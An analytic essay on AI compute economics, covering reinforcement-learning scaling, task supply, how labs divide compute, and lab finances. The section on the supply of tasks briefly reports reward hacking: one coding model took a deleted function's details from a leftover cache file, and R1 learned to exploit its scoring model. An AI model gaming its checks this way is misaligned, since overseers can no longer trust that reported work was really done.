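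Selecting this heavily makes sense only if the lab can tell good output from bad. Villalobos and colleagues think synthetic data are most promising in mathematics, programming and games, where a program can check the result. In those fields a lab can use compute to produce reliable training data, so the data get cheaper as chips do. Programs usually can't check text about history or law, or ordinary conversation, so a shortage of human text in these areas is more likely to limit the size of training runs.

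## Reinforcement learning as a use for cheaper computing

In reinforcement learning, a model improves by attempting tasks and receiving scores. This requires tasks and a way to check the model's attempts, but very little new human text. If reinforcement learning kept improving models at any scale, a shortage of text would not stop cheaper chips from leading to larger training runs.

### How a model learns from its own attempts

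*DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes how DeepSeek made R1-Zero by applying reinforcement learning directly to its pre-trained model, DeepSeek-V3. Each training step went like this:

1. The training program picked 32 questions with checkable answers, in fields such as mathematics and programming.
2. The model wrote 16 attempts at each question, reasoning at length before it answered.
3. A checker scored all 512 attempts. In mathematics it compared the final answer with the correct one, and in programming it ran the code against tests. Attempts also earned credit for following the required format.
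4. The program adjusted the model's weights (its parameters) to make the better attempts at each question more likely and the worse ones less likely.

The size of the adjustment depends on how each attempt compares with the others at the same question:

**advantage = (score − average score) ÷ standard deviation of the scores**

If 4 of the 16 attempts score 1 and the rest score 0, the correct ones get an advantage of 1.73 and the wrong ones −0.58. If all 16 succeed or all 16 fail, no attempt is better than another and the model learns nothing from the question.

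R1-Zero went through 10,400 of these steps. Its score on AIME, a mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, and its attempts became much longer. DeepSeek allowed 32,768 tokens per attempt at first, and 65,536 after step 8,200.

### Why a FLOP costs more in reinforcement learning

In pre-training, the whole text is known in advance, so chips can process thousands of tokens at once. In reinforcement learning, the model writes its attempts at a task one token at a time, because each token depends on those before it. The chips have to read the model's parameters from memory again for every token, and much of their capacity for arithmetic goes unused while they wait. Some chips may also sit idle until the longest attempts finish.

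In *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, Denain and Wu (2026) assume that chips run at 15% to 35% of their rated speed in pre-training and 5% to 20% in reinforcement learning. Their appendix gives 1% to 10% for reinforcement learning, without explaining the difference. Using the geometric mean of each range, a FLOP of reinforcement learning costs 2.3 times as much as a FLOP of pre-training with the main text's figures, or 7 times as much with the appendix's.

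DeepSeek's figures also suggest that reinforcement learning takes much more chip time per token than pre-training. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (Khatri, Madaan and colleagues, 2025) reports that R1-Zero's reinforcement learning took 100,000 chip-hours, or 3.75% as much as pre-training. Under DeepSeek's length limits, the model can have written at most 211 billion tokens in that time. That is 1.4% of the 14.8 trillion tokens that the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) gives for pre-training, so each token took at least 2.6 times as much chip time. Part of the difference is the extra work of writing each token before training on it.

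Adding a reinforcement learning stage that costs as much as pre-training therefore doubles the run's cost but increases its FLOP by only 44%, or 14% with the appendix's figures.

### How quickly labs scaled it up

OpenAI's launch presentation for o3 included a chart showing o3 with ten times the training compute of o1, which was released four months earlier. Epoch AI concluded in 2025 that the chart almost certainly covers only reinforcement learning, although the presenters did not say so.

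Developers spent little on reinforcement learning at first. R1-Zero's 100,000 chip-hours would have cost about $200,000 at $2 an hour. Epoch AI used a much higher estimate for R1, DeepSeek's follow-up to R1-Zero, of 2 trillion tokens and about 20% of the cost of pre-training. That is probably too high, because R1's further stages of reinforcement learning would have had to produce over eight times as many tokens as R1-Zero's maximum. In January 2025 Amodei wrote that spending $1 million instead of $0.1 million was enough for huge gains, and that companies were working to raise this spending to hundreds of millions and billions of dollars.

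Six months later, xAI announced in *Grok 4* (2025) that it had run reinforcement learning "at pretraining scale" on a cluster of 200,000 chips, with over ten times the compute used before. The announcement does not specify whether "scale" means FLOP or chip time. Epoch AI estimates that all of Grok 4's training took 246 million chip-hours and cost $490 million, but warns that xAI's statements are often vague.

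Those chip-hours, combined with Epoch AI's figure of 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP for the same model, imply that the chips ran at about 57% of their rated 16-bit speed, well above the ranges that Denain and Wu assume for either stage. Faster, less precise arithmetic could explain some of the difference, but Grok 4 may also have used considerably fewer FLOP than Epoch AI estimates. In that case, the largest run has more than doubled in size since 2025.

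Later models vary widely in how much post-training they use relative to pre-training. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) reports a post-training budget equal to more than 10% of the pre-training cost. *Introducing Composer 1.5*, from the AI coding tool company Cursor, reports 20 times as much reinforcement learning as for its previous model, on the same pre-trained base. Post-training used more compute than pre-training that base. Cursor is much smaller than the leading labs, so its ratio may not apply to them.

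### Why the fast growth could not last

When reinforcement learning made up 1% of the cost of a training run, a lab could do ten times more of it with little effect on the total cost. Ord pointed out in *How Well Does RL Scale?* (2025) that this is no longer true once reinforcement learning costs as much as pre-training. The table extends his arithmetic and shows how long a lab with a flat budget would have to wait for cheaper chips to cover each tenfold increase, assuming that pre-training stays the same size and FLOP per dollar rises 1.49-fold a year.

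| Reinforcement learning as a share of pre-training | Increase in the cost of the whole run | Time for cheaper chips to cover it |
|---|---|---|
| From 1% to 10% | 1.09-fold | 3 months |
| From 10% to 100% | 1.8-fold | 1.5 years |
| From 100% to 1,000% | 5.5-fold | 4.3 years |
| From 1,000% to 10,000% | 9.2-fold | 5.6 years |

Epoch AI similarly forecast in 2025 that if labs kept increasing reinforcement learning compute tenfold every few months, it would catch up with total training compute within about a year. After that, it would grow only as fast as the total, about fourfold a year. Grok 4 seems to have reached that point within months. Ord thought in October 2025 that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic were close to it.

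### The S-shaped curve

Khatri and colleagues used more than 400,000 chip-hours to measure how much reinforcement learning improves a model. They trained models on mathematics problems, tested them on 1,000 problems kept out of training, and fitted this curve:

**R = R₀ + (A − R₀) ÷ (1 + (M/C)^B)**

R is the share of attempts that succeed after C units of compute, and R₀ is the share at the start. A is the ceiling, the success rate that the curve approaches as compute grows. M is the compute at which the model has made half its possible gain, and B sets how steeply the curve rises.

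Their largest run trained a model with 8 billion parameters for 100,000 chip-hours. A curve fitted to the first half of the run closely predicted the second half. Their best recipe had a ceiling of 61% on these problems, so more compute would never have brought this model much above that.

B was about 2 for this recipe in a set of shorter runs. At that value, a run achieves 80% of its possible gain at twice the midpoint compute (M) and 99% at ten times M. Beyond that, a lab has little reason to continue, even if chips are very cheap. If customers paid in proportion to the success rate, the most profitable run would grow only 14% a year as chips get cheaper, based on the profit calculation in the section on diminishing returns. If methods also became three times more efficient each year, that run would shrink by 45% a year.

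The ceiling is specific to a model, recipe and set of problems, and labs can raise it. In one recipe, more precise arithmetic in the model's last layer raised it from 0.52 to 0.61. Longer attempts slowed early progress but raised the ceiling, and so did larger batches of problems. A much larger model, Meta's Llama 4 Scout, overtook the 8-billion-parameter model using a sixth of the reinforcement learning compute that the smaller model used. A lab near its ceiling therefore has good reason to switch to a larger model or longer attempts, both of which take more compute per step.

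It is uncertain how soon the ceiling matters in practice. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) trained a model with 14 billion parameters and found that an S-curve and a straight line on a logarithmic scale both fitted the results well. A success rate can't exceed 100%, so the improvement must eventually level off, but those runs were too short to show where.

Wiesner, O'Neill and colleagues (2025), in *Efficiency Will Not Lead to Sustainable Reasoning AI*, argue that reasoning models have no natural saturation point, so developers will reinvest any efficiency gain in more computation. They contrast this with 2010 to 2018, when computation in data centres grew 550% but electricity use grew only about 6%, partly because demand for older services levelled off. Their argument is plausible for the industry as a whole if labs keep finding harder tasks, but it is inconsistent with the measured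 curves for a single model on a fixed set of tasks.

### Ord's case that returns are poor

Ord compared two charts that OpenAI published for o1. Using 100 times more compute for reinforcement learning raised the model's AIME score from about 33% to 66%, while letting it reason with 100 times more compute raised the score from about 20% to 80%. At those slopes, going from 20% to 80% through training alone would take 10,000 times more reinforcement learning compute. Ord combined this with estimates of how inference trades off against pre-training, and calculated that matching the gain between successive GPT generations would take about a million times more reinforcement learning compute.

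The calculation is rough. The slopes come mainly from one mathematics competition, and OpenAI removed the numbers from the compute axes. The last step combines estimates made for different models and tasks. It also assumes a fixed recipe, although recipes have been improving. Cursor's model kept getting better at coding through its 20-fold increase. This is some evidence that gains don't stop abruptly, but Cursor measured them on its own test and gives no rate of return.

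In *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, 2025), Ord attributes the poor returns to how little information each attempt provides. In pre-training, each token provides up to 16 bits early on and perhaps 3 bits later. A pass-or-fail score provides at most one bit for a whole attempt, and it reaches that maximum only when the model succeeds about half the time. At a 1% success rate, it provides 0.08 bits on average. An attempt of 10,000 tokens therefore yields at most 0.0001 bits per token, and an attempt of a million tokens yields at most 0.000001.

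According to the article, these are upper limits on what a model could learn, and some bits are worth far more than others. Knowing whether an answer is right is more valuable than knowing the exact wording of a hasty internet comment. R1-Zero made about 5.3 million attempts, so its correctness scores contained at most two thirds of a megabyte of information, yet its AIME score rose fivefold. A small amount of information seems to be enough for a large improvement when the base model already has most of the knowledge it needs.

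Labs can also get more than one bit from an attempt. Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5* describes attempts of hundreds of thousands of tokens, where one bad decision hardly affects the final score. Cursor inserts a short written hint where the model went wrong, and trains the model to behave as it would have with the hint. This eases the information limit, at least for mistakes the lab can identify.

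### Skills that nobody tests

Ord's best guess is that reinforcement learning makes models much better at the tasks they are trained on but generalises less to other skills than pre-training does. If so, each new skill would need its own training tasks and compute, and customers whose work doesn't resemble those tasks would gain little from a larger run.

Some newer evidence is more encouraging. The *MiMo-V2-Flash Technical Report* (2026) found that large-scale practice on coding tasks also improved results in mathematics, general reasoning and other work with tools. But these skills have standard tests, and most are close to programming. Khatri and colleagues saw a warning sign in runs with small batches, where scores on outside tests stopped improving while scores on problems like those in training kept rising. Neither result is much evidence about skills that have no test.

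### The supply of tasks

Reinforcement learning needs tasks that a program can check and that the model sometimes fails. If a model solves a problem 99% of the time, 16 attempts at it will all succeed in about 85% of cases, and the compute spent on them is wasted. As the model improves, more of the existing tasks become useless in this way. Composer 2.5 began to get most of its problems right during training, so Cursor had to keep selecting and creating harder ones. Cursor used 25 times as many synthetic tasks as it had for the previous model.

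For software, labs can make these tasks in bulk. Each task needs an environment, a working copy of some software in which the model can act and a checker can test the result. DeepSeek trained V3.2 with 1,800 environments and 85,000 prompts. The *Qwen3-Coder-Next Technical Report* (2026) describes about 800,000 checkable programming tasks, many of which Alibaba's researchers made by inserting bugs into existing programs. Cursor deletes a feature from a program, has the model rebuild it, and checks the result with the program's own tests.

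AI agents now do much of the work of building training tasks. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) says that building good tasks used to take a lot of manual effort. It describes an agent that checks whether a public software project will run, designs changes to it, and writes the criteria for success. Cheaper compute therefore also makes programming tasks cheaper to build, so their supply can grow along with the training that uses them.

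Harder tasks give the model more chances to cheat. In one case, Composer 2.5 recovered a deleted function's details from a leftover cache file instead of working them out. The problem is worse where no program can check the answer. For general questions, DeepSeek had a second model score R1's answers, but found that longer training on those scores taught R1 to exploit the scoring, so it used the scores only in the last 400 of that stage's 1,700 steps. On such tasks, the quality of the checker limits how much compute a lab can use, however cheap compute is.

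### Time

Cheaper chips let a lab run more attempts at once, but they don't shorten the longest one. At an assumed 50 tokens a second, a million-token attempt takes over five hours. *MoE Proxy Models for Low-Cost Failure Reproduction and Diagnosis* (2026) measured about 50 minutes for one step of reinforcement learning on DeepSeek-V3.2 with 512 chips. At that pace, R1-Zero's 10,400 steps would take almost a year.

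Labs can have some chips generate new attempts while others update the model. In Khatri and colleagues' experiments, this worked best when the updates were at most eight steps ahead of the attempts. Models can also learn to reason in fewer tokens. Epoch AI found that reaching about 27% on FrontierMath, a test of advanced mathematics, took 43 million tokens in April 2025 and 5 million that December. Labs may use that saving to train on longer tasks, and then each step would take as long as before.

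### One large run or many smaller ones

A good deal of reinforcement learning happens outside the run that produces the released model. For DeepSeek-V3.2, DeepSeek trained separate specialist models in six areas, including mathematics, programming and search, using large-scale reinforcement learning for each. These models then generated training data for the final model, which performed almost as well as the specialists and closed the gap after further reinforcement learning. With cheaper compute, developers could train more specialists without making any single run larger.

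Experiments take another share of the compute. The largest run by Khatri and colleagues used at most a quarter of their total chip-hours, and Epoch AI expects that labs may need many parallel trials to find out which problems and scoring methods work. Reinforcement learning can also delay the next big pre-training run, because a lab can keep improving an old base model, as OpenAI did with GPT-4o. Bob McGrew, OpenAI's former head of research, wrote in a post quoted by Transformer that pre-training was "just waiting for reasoning to catch up to log-linear returns", the point at which each equal gain takes a fixed multiple of the compute.

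Other evidence suggests that reinforcement learning makes large pre-training runs more valuable. Rush reports in *A technical report on Composer 2* that lower pre-training loss led to better results from subsequent reinforcement learning. This fits Khatri and colleagues' finding that a larger model had a higher ceiling. Epoch AI expected OpenAI to return to larger training runs once it had worked out how to scale post-training productively.

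Reinforcement learning probably makes the largest runs bigger, but by less than the growth in spending on it suggests. Part of the money goes to specialists, experiments and building tasks, and the rest buys fewer FLOP per dollar than it would in pre-training. Reinforcement learning may have a larger effect by giving labs a reason to train bigger base models, since a bigger base is among the surest ways to keep improving once a lab has nearly reached the limit of its current one. Cursor built Composer 2.5 on a base model from the Chinese lab Moonshot, and is now training a much larger model from scratch with ten times the total compute.

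## The division of computing between experiments, final runs and serving users

Labs need chips for experiments and for serving customers as well as for reinforcement learning, so a lab's total compute can grow quickly while its largest run stays the same size. Labs seldom publish how they divide their compute, but leaked accounts and two stock market listings give a rough picture.

### What the accounts show

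The best-documented case is OpenAI in 2024. Documents it shared with investors that September put the year's spending at $3 billion for training compute, $1.8 billion for inference, and $1 billion for research compute. The research figure was one year's share of a larger bill spread over "multiple years". Epoch AI guessed that this meant two years, which makes the full research bill $2 billion and total R&D compute $5 billion. If it meant four years, the total would be $7 billion. *OpenAI Losses Increased Nearly 8X in 2025, With Spending Hitting $34 Billion*, published by Where's Your Ed At, gives an audited figure of $7.81 billion for all of OpenAI's R&D costs in 2024, including staff, so $5 billion for compute is plausible.

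About 10% of that $5 billion went to the final runs of released models. Most of this went to GPT-4.5, which Epoch AI estimated was trained on 40,000 to 100,000 chips for 90 to 165 days, at $1.50 to $3 per chip-hour. The middle of each range gives a cost of about $390 million, while the lowest values give $130 million and the highest give $1.2 billion.

Two Chinese labs, MiniMax and Z.ai, had to disclose their R&D compute spending when they listed in Hong Kong in January 2026. Denain and Wu compared it with the cost of the models each lab released about one quarter later, using this formula:

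**cost of a run = FLOP ÷ (peak FLOP per second of one chip × utilisation × 3,600) × price per chip-hour**

On the chips that Denain and Wu assume, a pre-training run of 10²⁵ FLOP costs about $26 million with middling values for price and utilisation, which is the fraction of the chip's peak speed that the run achieves. The cost is $12 million with the most favourable values in their ranges and $56 million with the least favourable.

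By this method, final runs took 22.6% of R&D compute spending at MiniMax and 12.3% at Z.ai. MiniMax's figure depends heavily on one video model, Hailuo 02, which could have cost from $5 million to $51 million. Without the Hailuo models, MiniMax's share drops to about 12%, though that is too low because the total still includes the lab's video research. Z.ai's share may be too high because its disclosed spending leaves out hardware it owns.

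Denain and Wu expected companies following OpenAI to need fewer experiments than it does, since they can copy what already works. MiniMax fits that expectation but Z.ai doesn't, and three companies are too few to settle the question.

These are shares of spending, and final runs usually keep chips busier than experiments do. If experiments achieved half the utilisation of final runs, spending 10% of the money on final runs would give them about 18% of the FLOP.

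The table also includes inference. The final-run shares for MiniMax and Z.ai are based on twelve months of spending, but the dollar figures cover only nine months for MiniMax and six for Z.ai.

| Lab and period | R&D compute | Inference | R&D share of the two | Final runs' share of R&D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2024 | $5 billion | $1.8 billion | 74% | 9.6% |
| OpenAI, 2025 | $8–11 billion | $6–8 billion | 50–64% | unknown |
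| Anthropic, 2025 | $4.1 billion | $2.7 billion | 60% | unknown |
| MiniMax, first three quarters of 2025 | $142 million | $38 million | 79% | 22.6% |
| Z.ai, first half of 2025 | $183 million | $9 million | 95% | 12.3% |

Epoch AI estimated the Anthropic figures from press reports and calls them somewhat speculative. Anthropic's more recent accounts don't help much because, as Sacra points out, the compute expense in them covers more than serving customers.

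Sources disagree about how OpenAI divided its computing between R&D and inference in 2025. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) describes a roughly even split. Sacra puts inference at $8.4 billion, about half of the $16 billion OpenAI reportedly spent on cloud computing. But Cape Fear Advisors' *OpenAI, adding it up* reports audited payments to Microsoft of $10.59 billion for R&D and $6.05 billion for cost of revenue, a split of about 64 to 36. OpenAI may record some inference costs, such as those of serving free users, under other headings. By either estimate, R&D's share fell from 2024, even though R&D spending rose by at least half.

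The fall in R&D's share may already have reversed. OpenAI committed to spending about $50 billion on compute in 2026, and Sacra projects that inference will account for $14.1 billion, or 28% of that. If both figures hold, R&D's share will be about as large as it was in 2024. The inference projection may be too low, given how fast the use of coding agents has grown.

### GPT-5 and GPT-6 Astra

GPT-5 is the clearest case of a lab shrinking its final run while its total compute grew. Each earlier generation of GPT used about a hundred times more compute than the one before, and Transformer calculates that GPT-5 would have needed 10²⁷ FLOP of pre-training to continue that pattern. GPT-5 probably used less compute than GPT-4.5.

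Epoch AI explains the choice with round numbers. Suppose GPT-4.5 cost $200 million to pre-train and $2 million to post-train (less than the estimate above). New ways of training models to reason cut the pre-training needed for a given performance about tenfold, so spending $20 million on pre-training and the same $2 million on post-training would have matched GPT-4.5's performance.

This explains why OpenAI could use less compute, but it could also have applied the new methods to a model as large as GPT-4.5 to get an even better model. Epoch AI thinks OpenAI lacked the time. Post-training a larger model takes more experiments, each slower and more expensive, and it needs good training tasks that OpenAI didn't yet have. Meanwhile, Anthropic's models were beating OpenAI's at coding. If GPT-5's final training run cost no more than GPT-4.5's, it took at most about 4% of the $9 billion that OpenAI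 was projected to spend on R&D compute in 2025.

Epoch AI predicted in September 2025 that GPT-6 would probably use more training compute than GPT-4.5, and it did. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reports that Astra came from OpenAI's largest training run, on more than 100,000 chips in Texas. OpenAI has not published how many FLOP the run used. A run on 100,000 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips would use 5 × 10²⁶ to 1.4 × 10²⁷ FLOP if it lasted three to six months and each chip ran at 25% to 35% of its peak of about 2.5 × 10¹⁵ FLOP per second. The New York Times figure of nearly 10²⁷ is within that range.

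The same arithmetic gives about 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP for GPT-4.5, so OpenAI's largest run grew roughly fivefold in a little under two years. OpenAI's total compute grew much faster. Epoch AI estimates that the company had the equivalent of 103,000 H100 chips (Nvidia's previous generation) at the end of 2023, 386,000 a year later and 1.7 million at the end of 2025. Interpolating between those dates suggests that GPT-4.5 used about 30% of OpenAI's capacity while it was training in mid-2024. Astra's chips were equivalent to about 250,000 H100s, or about 10% of what OpenAI probably had in spring 2026.

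Both percentages are rough, because the size of GPT-4.5's cluster is uncertain by a factor of 2.5. But the fall of about threefold is probably too large to be an artefact of that uncertainty. OpenAI has been devoting a smaller share of its compute to its largest run, even as that run has kept growing.

### Smaller models trained for longer

One reason to change the division is that a large model costs more every time someone uses it. The Chinchilla scaling law ignores that cost. Sardana, Portes and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond Chinchilla-Optimal*, instead looked for the model that reaches a given loss with the least compute over its whole life:

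**lifetime FLOP = 6ND + 2NT**

N is the number of parameters, D is the number of training tokens, as in the Chinchilla formula, and T is the number of tokens the model will process for customers. A smaller N reduces the compute needed for both training and serving, but the lab then has to raise D to keep the loss the same.

The table applies this to a model as good as one from a balanced run of 6 × 10²⁶ FLOP, using the corrected Chinchilla fit. Each row shows the cheapest way to reach that quality for a given amount of customer use.

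| Tokens served | Parameters | Training tokens | Training FLOP | Lifetime FLOP | Lifetime FLOP with the balanced model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.5 trillion | 39 trillion | 6 × 10²⁶ | 6 × 10²⁶ | 6 × 10²⁶ |
| 100 trillion | 1.6 trillion | 70 trillion | 6.6 × 10²⁶ | 9.8 × 10²⁶ | 1.1 × 10²⁷ |
| 1,000 trillion | 0.9 trillion | 210 trillion | 1.1 × 10²⁷ | 2.9 × 10²⁷ | 5.7 × 10²⁷ |
| 10,000 trillion | 0.6 trillion | 820 trillion | 3 × 10²⁷ | 1.5 × 10²⁸ | 5.1 × 10²⁸ |

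The third row is probably closest to a leading lab's position. In that row, serving 1,000 trillion tokens with the balanced model would take about 8.5 times as much compute as training it. OpenAI's ratio of serving to final training runs would be about ten to one if half its compute served customers and a tenth of the other half went to final runs. The lab in the third row halves its lifetime compute by training a model about a third of the size on five times as much text.

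In this calculation, heavy use makes the model smaller but nearly doubles the FLOP used to train it, so a move to smaller models does not necessarily mean that training runs are shrinking. Cheaper chips strengthen this effect if they lead customers to use more tokens.

The run in the third row needs about twice the 100 trillion tokens of good web text that Villalobos and colleagues estimated, and the run in the last row needs more than labs could get even by repeating text. A lab limited to 100 trillion tokens would stop at a model half the size of the balanced one, with a run of about 7.6 × 10²⁶ FLOP. Smaller models may also have a lower performance ceiling in reinforcement learning, which is a reason not to shrink them as far as pre-training loss alone would suggest.

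### Longer reasoning in place of a larger run

A lab can also improve performance without more training by letting an existing model compute for longer on hard questions. Ord (2025), in *Inference Scaling and AI Governance*, cites a 2023 estimate by Villalobos and Atkinson that ten times more inference compute on a task improves performance as much as three to ten times more pre-training compute. The gains often level off after inference compute has grown by a few orders of magnitude. The estimate predates reasoning models, so the exact range may have changed.

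Using more computing to answer questions is attractive because a lab can do it only where it helps. Ord gives the example of spending a thousand times more on a hard mathematics problem than on a simple question, whereas a larger model makes every answer more expensive, even for simple questions.

Whether a larger training run or longer reasoning takes less computing therefore depends on how often customers need the extra ability. Suppose the balanced model from the first row of the table serves 1,000 trillion tokens. A training run ten times larger would take 5.4 × 10²⁷ more FLOP. The resulting model would have about 3.3 times as many parameters, which would add another 1.15 × 10²⁸ FLOP to the computing needed to serve those tokens. If ten times more inference improved results as much as ten times more training, longer reasoning would take less computing as long as hard tasks made up less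 than about 37% of tokens. At the low end of the estimate, matching the larger run would take about 125 times more inference on each hard task, and the break-even share would fall to about 3%.

Letting a model reason for longer is a good substitute for training a better one when hard tasks are rare, but a poor one when they make up most of a lab's business. Coding agents constantly work on hard tasks, so a lab that sells mainly to programmers has more reason to train a better model than a lab whose customers mostly want quick answers.

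Newer chips make inference a more attractive use of computing, because they have improved faster at moving data than at arithmetic. Epoch AI finds that capacity for running agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while compute capacity grew 2.6-fold. If prices follow the same pattern, the cost of an agent's work will fall faster than the cost of a FLOP of pre-training. Reinforcement learning should also benefit, since the model spends much of that stage writing attempts.

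Ord considered a future in which training compute plateaus at about the level of GPT-5 and further progress comes from inference. Astra has since made that scenario out of date. Ord also described labs having models reason at length to produce training data. This counts as R&D, but most of it happens outside the final training run.

### Automated research

Experiments already use most R&D compute, and AI systems that do research could make experiments even more valuable. Human researchers can design and interpret only a limited number of them. If AI agents lift that limit, a lab will have more ideas worth testing than it has the compute to test.

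Labs are planning for automated research. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, interprets the company's share prospectus to mean that its core business plan is "closing the loop", or using AI to improve AI, and that it will lose to its rivals if it doesn't achieve this. *GPT 6*, a web page that collects statements about OpenAI's models, includes an April 2026 remark that OpenAI loved its video generator Sora but needed to "concentrate our compute and our product capacity" on automated researchers and companies.

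A simple model gives an idea of how far this could cut the final run's share. Suppose a lab gets the same benefit from each doubling of effective compute, whether it comes from a larger run or from better methods. A larger run improves one year's model, while a better method also helps the models after it. The best division is then:

**final run ÷ experiments = 1 ÷ (λ × g × Y)**

Here g is the natural logarithm of the yearly gain from better methods, λ (lambda) is the percentage by which g rises when the lab does 1% more experiments, and Y is the number of years for which a new method stays useful. If methods improve threefold a year (g = 1.1), λ is 0.5 and Y is 4, the final run should get about 31% of R&D compute.

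OpenAI's share was about 10%, which would require λ × g × Y to be 9. That seems high if experiments are only for improving methods. Some of the difference probably comes from spending on training data and on models that OpenAI never released. As a rough estimate from the formula, if a lab started at 10% and automation doubled g, so that methods improved ninefold a year instead of threefold, the final run's share would fall to about 5%. That would be a big change in strategy, but it would happen only once, and a lab whose compute grows fourfold a year would make up for it in about six months.

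Automated researchers also give labs a reason to train large models, because a better base model should make a better researcher. OpenAI told Axios that Astra was its first model for which other models played a significant role in supervising training. Labs still need large runs to check that what worked in small experiments works at full size.

### Why the large run keeps its place

Customers and training compete for the same chips on any given day, but over a few years revenue from customers helps pay for training. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI earned about $6 billion while GPT-5 was its flagship, from August to December 2025, and spent about $4 billion on inference compute. The other $2 billion had to cover staff and everything else, so it would not have paid for OpenAI's R&D, but without those customers the lab would have had to raise even more from investors.

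A better base model also makes inference more valuable. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that Astra did better than the company's previous model in a simulation of office-style computer work and took about 47% less time per task. On a test of turning software flaws into working attacks, it succeeded 42% of the time, up from 30%, and used substantially fewer tokens. If a model finishes a job with half the compute, the lab can serve twice as many customers with the same chips. Such an improvement is worth more to a lab that devotes more chips to inference.

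This tends to keep the share of compute that goes to the largest run from falling very low. Suppose a lab has $10 billion in revenue after the cost of serving customers, and doubling its largest run would raise that by 7%, or $700 million. If the lab spends 6% of a $10 billion compute budget on the run, doubling it costs another $600 million, which is barely worthwhile. If the share has dropped to 0.1%, doubling the run costs only $10 million more and brings in the same $700 million. A lab would let its share fall that far only if larger runs had almost stopped improving its models, or if something other than money, such as a shortage of data, prevented a larger run.

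### How long a falling share could offset growth

If OpenAI's total compute kept quadrupling every year, the largest run would stay the same size only if its share fell by three quarters a year. The time this could go on is:

**years = ln(starting share ÷ lowest acceptable share) ÷ ln(yearly growth in compute)**

GPT-4.5 took about 6% of OpenAI's compute spending in 2024, so the table starts there.

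| Yearly growth in the lab's compute | Share after one year | Years until the share is 1% | Years until it is 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4-fold | 1.5% | 1.3 | 3.0 |
| 2.5-fold | 2.4% | 2.0 | 4.5 |
| 1.49-fold (flat spending, cheaper chips) | 4.0% | 4.5 | 10.3 |

If a lab's compute grows fourfold a year, even drastic changes in how it divides that compute would hold the size of its largest training run steady only briefly. Cutting R&D from half of its compute to a quarter, and the largest run from 10% of R&D compute to 5%, would offset just one year's growth.

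A shift in how labs divide their compute could more plausibly keep training runs from growing once the labs' total compute grows more slowly. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that OpenAI and Anthropic used 15% to 20% of the world's working AI chips at the end of 2025 and could take most of the rest within about five years. After that, their compute could grow only as fast as the world's supply. If its spending stayed flat, a lab could keep its largest run the same size for more than four years before that run's share of its compute fell to 1%.

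The share of OpenAI's computing capacity used for its largest training run fell about threefold between GPT-4.5 and Astra, too slowly to stop the largest run from more than doubling each year. The share may rise again with the next run. PC Gamer's *Jensen Huang says 100,000 Nvidia GPUs were used* reports plans to bring 400,000 chips online for Astra's successor. If those chips are like Astra's and OpenAI puts all of them into one run at the start of 2027, that run would use about 14% of its capacity, assuming capacity keeps growing at the recent rate, compared with about 10% for Astra.

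## Revenue, capital and the price of chips

A lab pays for compute out of its revenue, and when revenue falls short it needs money from investors or lenders. Their money can support spending that grows faster than revenue, but not for long, because the gap between spending and revenue grows faster than either.

Suppose a lab has $50 billion of revenue left this year after all its other costs and spends all of it on compute. It also has $200 billion in the bank. If that remaining revenue doubles every year while compute spending triples, the lab will be $50 billion short next year and $250 billion short the year after. Its cash will run out about seven months into that second year. The table shows the result for other growth rates, assuming each year's shortfall is spread evenly over the year.

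| Yearly growth in compute spending | Yearly growth in revenue | How long $200 billion lasts | How long $400 billion lasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.5-fold | 2-fold | 1.3 years | 1.8 years |
| 3-fold | 2-fold | 1.6 years | 2.1 years |
| 2.5-fold | 2-fold | 2.2 years | 2.7 years |
| 2-fold | 1.5-fold | 2.4 years | 3.1 years |

A second $200 billion buys only six to nine more months, so over periods longer than a few years, spending on compute can grow only about as fast as revenue.

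That limit would slow the growth of training runs but might not stop it. If each year revenue rose by half and compute got a third cheaper, a lab funded by its revenue could make its largest run 2.25 times larger while spending the same share of its budget on it. For runs to stop growing, revenue would have to fall, or compute would have to stop getting cheaper while revenue stayed flat.

### Two labs' finances

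Anthropic published its S-1, the prospectus a US company files before selling shares to the public, on 26 October 2026. *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers* (Tully, 2026) reports second-quarter revenue of $11.6 billion and compute costs of $5.6 billion. An amended version a week later added third-quarter results, which *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) describes in detail.

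| Anthropic | Revenue | Compute and infrastructure | Compute cost per dollar of revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| First half of 2025 | $1.2 billion | about $2.3 billion | about $2.00 |
| First quarter of 2026 | $4.7 billion | about $3.4 billion | about $0.72 |
| Second quarter of 2026 | $11.6 billion | $5.6 billion | $0.48 |
| Third quarter of 2026 | $17.0 billion | $9.9 billion | $0.58 |

In the first half of 2026, Anthropic brought in about $3.45 billion more cash than it used, even after capital spending. According to Zinner (2026), in *Who Anthropic Pays, and Who Pays Anthropic*, the company explained the improvement up to June by saying that it had committed to most of its capacity in advance, so its costs did not rise and fall with demand.

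Anthropic's third quarter was worse. Cape Fear Advisors (2026) calculate in *Anthropic, Amended* that compute costs rose 77% from the quarter before while revenue rose 47%. If both kept growing at those rates, compute costs would exceed revenue by the second quarter of 2027. Anthropic went from an operating profit of $974 million to a loss of $567 million. The loss included a $2 billion non-cash charge for matching employees' donations. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* that the company was still profitable without that charge and stock-based pay, but its adjusted margin fell from 19% to 15%. Price cuts and discounts also reduced revenue growth by about $600 million.

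OpenAI is much further from covering its costs with revenue. Cape Fear Advisors, in *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, gives OpenAI's reported 2025 results as $13.07 billion in revenue and $34 billion in costs, for an operating loss of $20.92 billion, or $1.60 per dollar of revenue. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI has committed about $50 billion to compute for 2026, roughly triple its 2025 budget.

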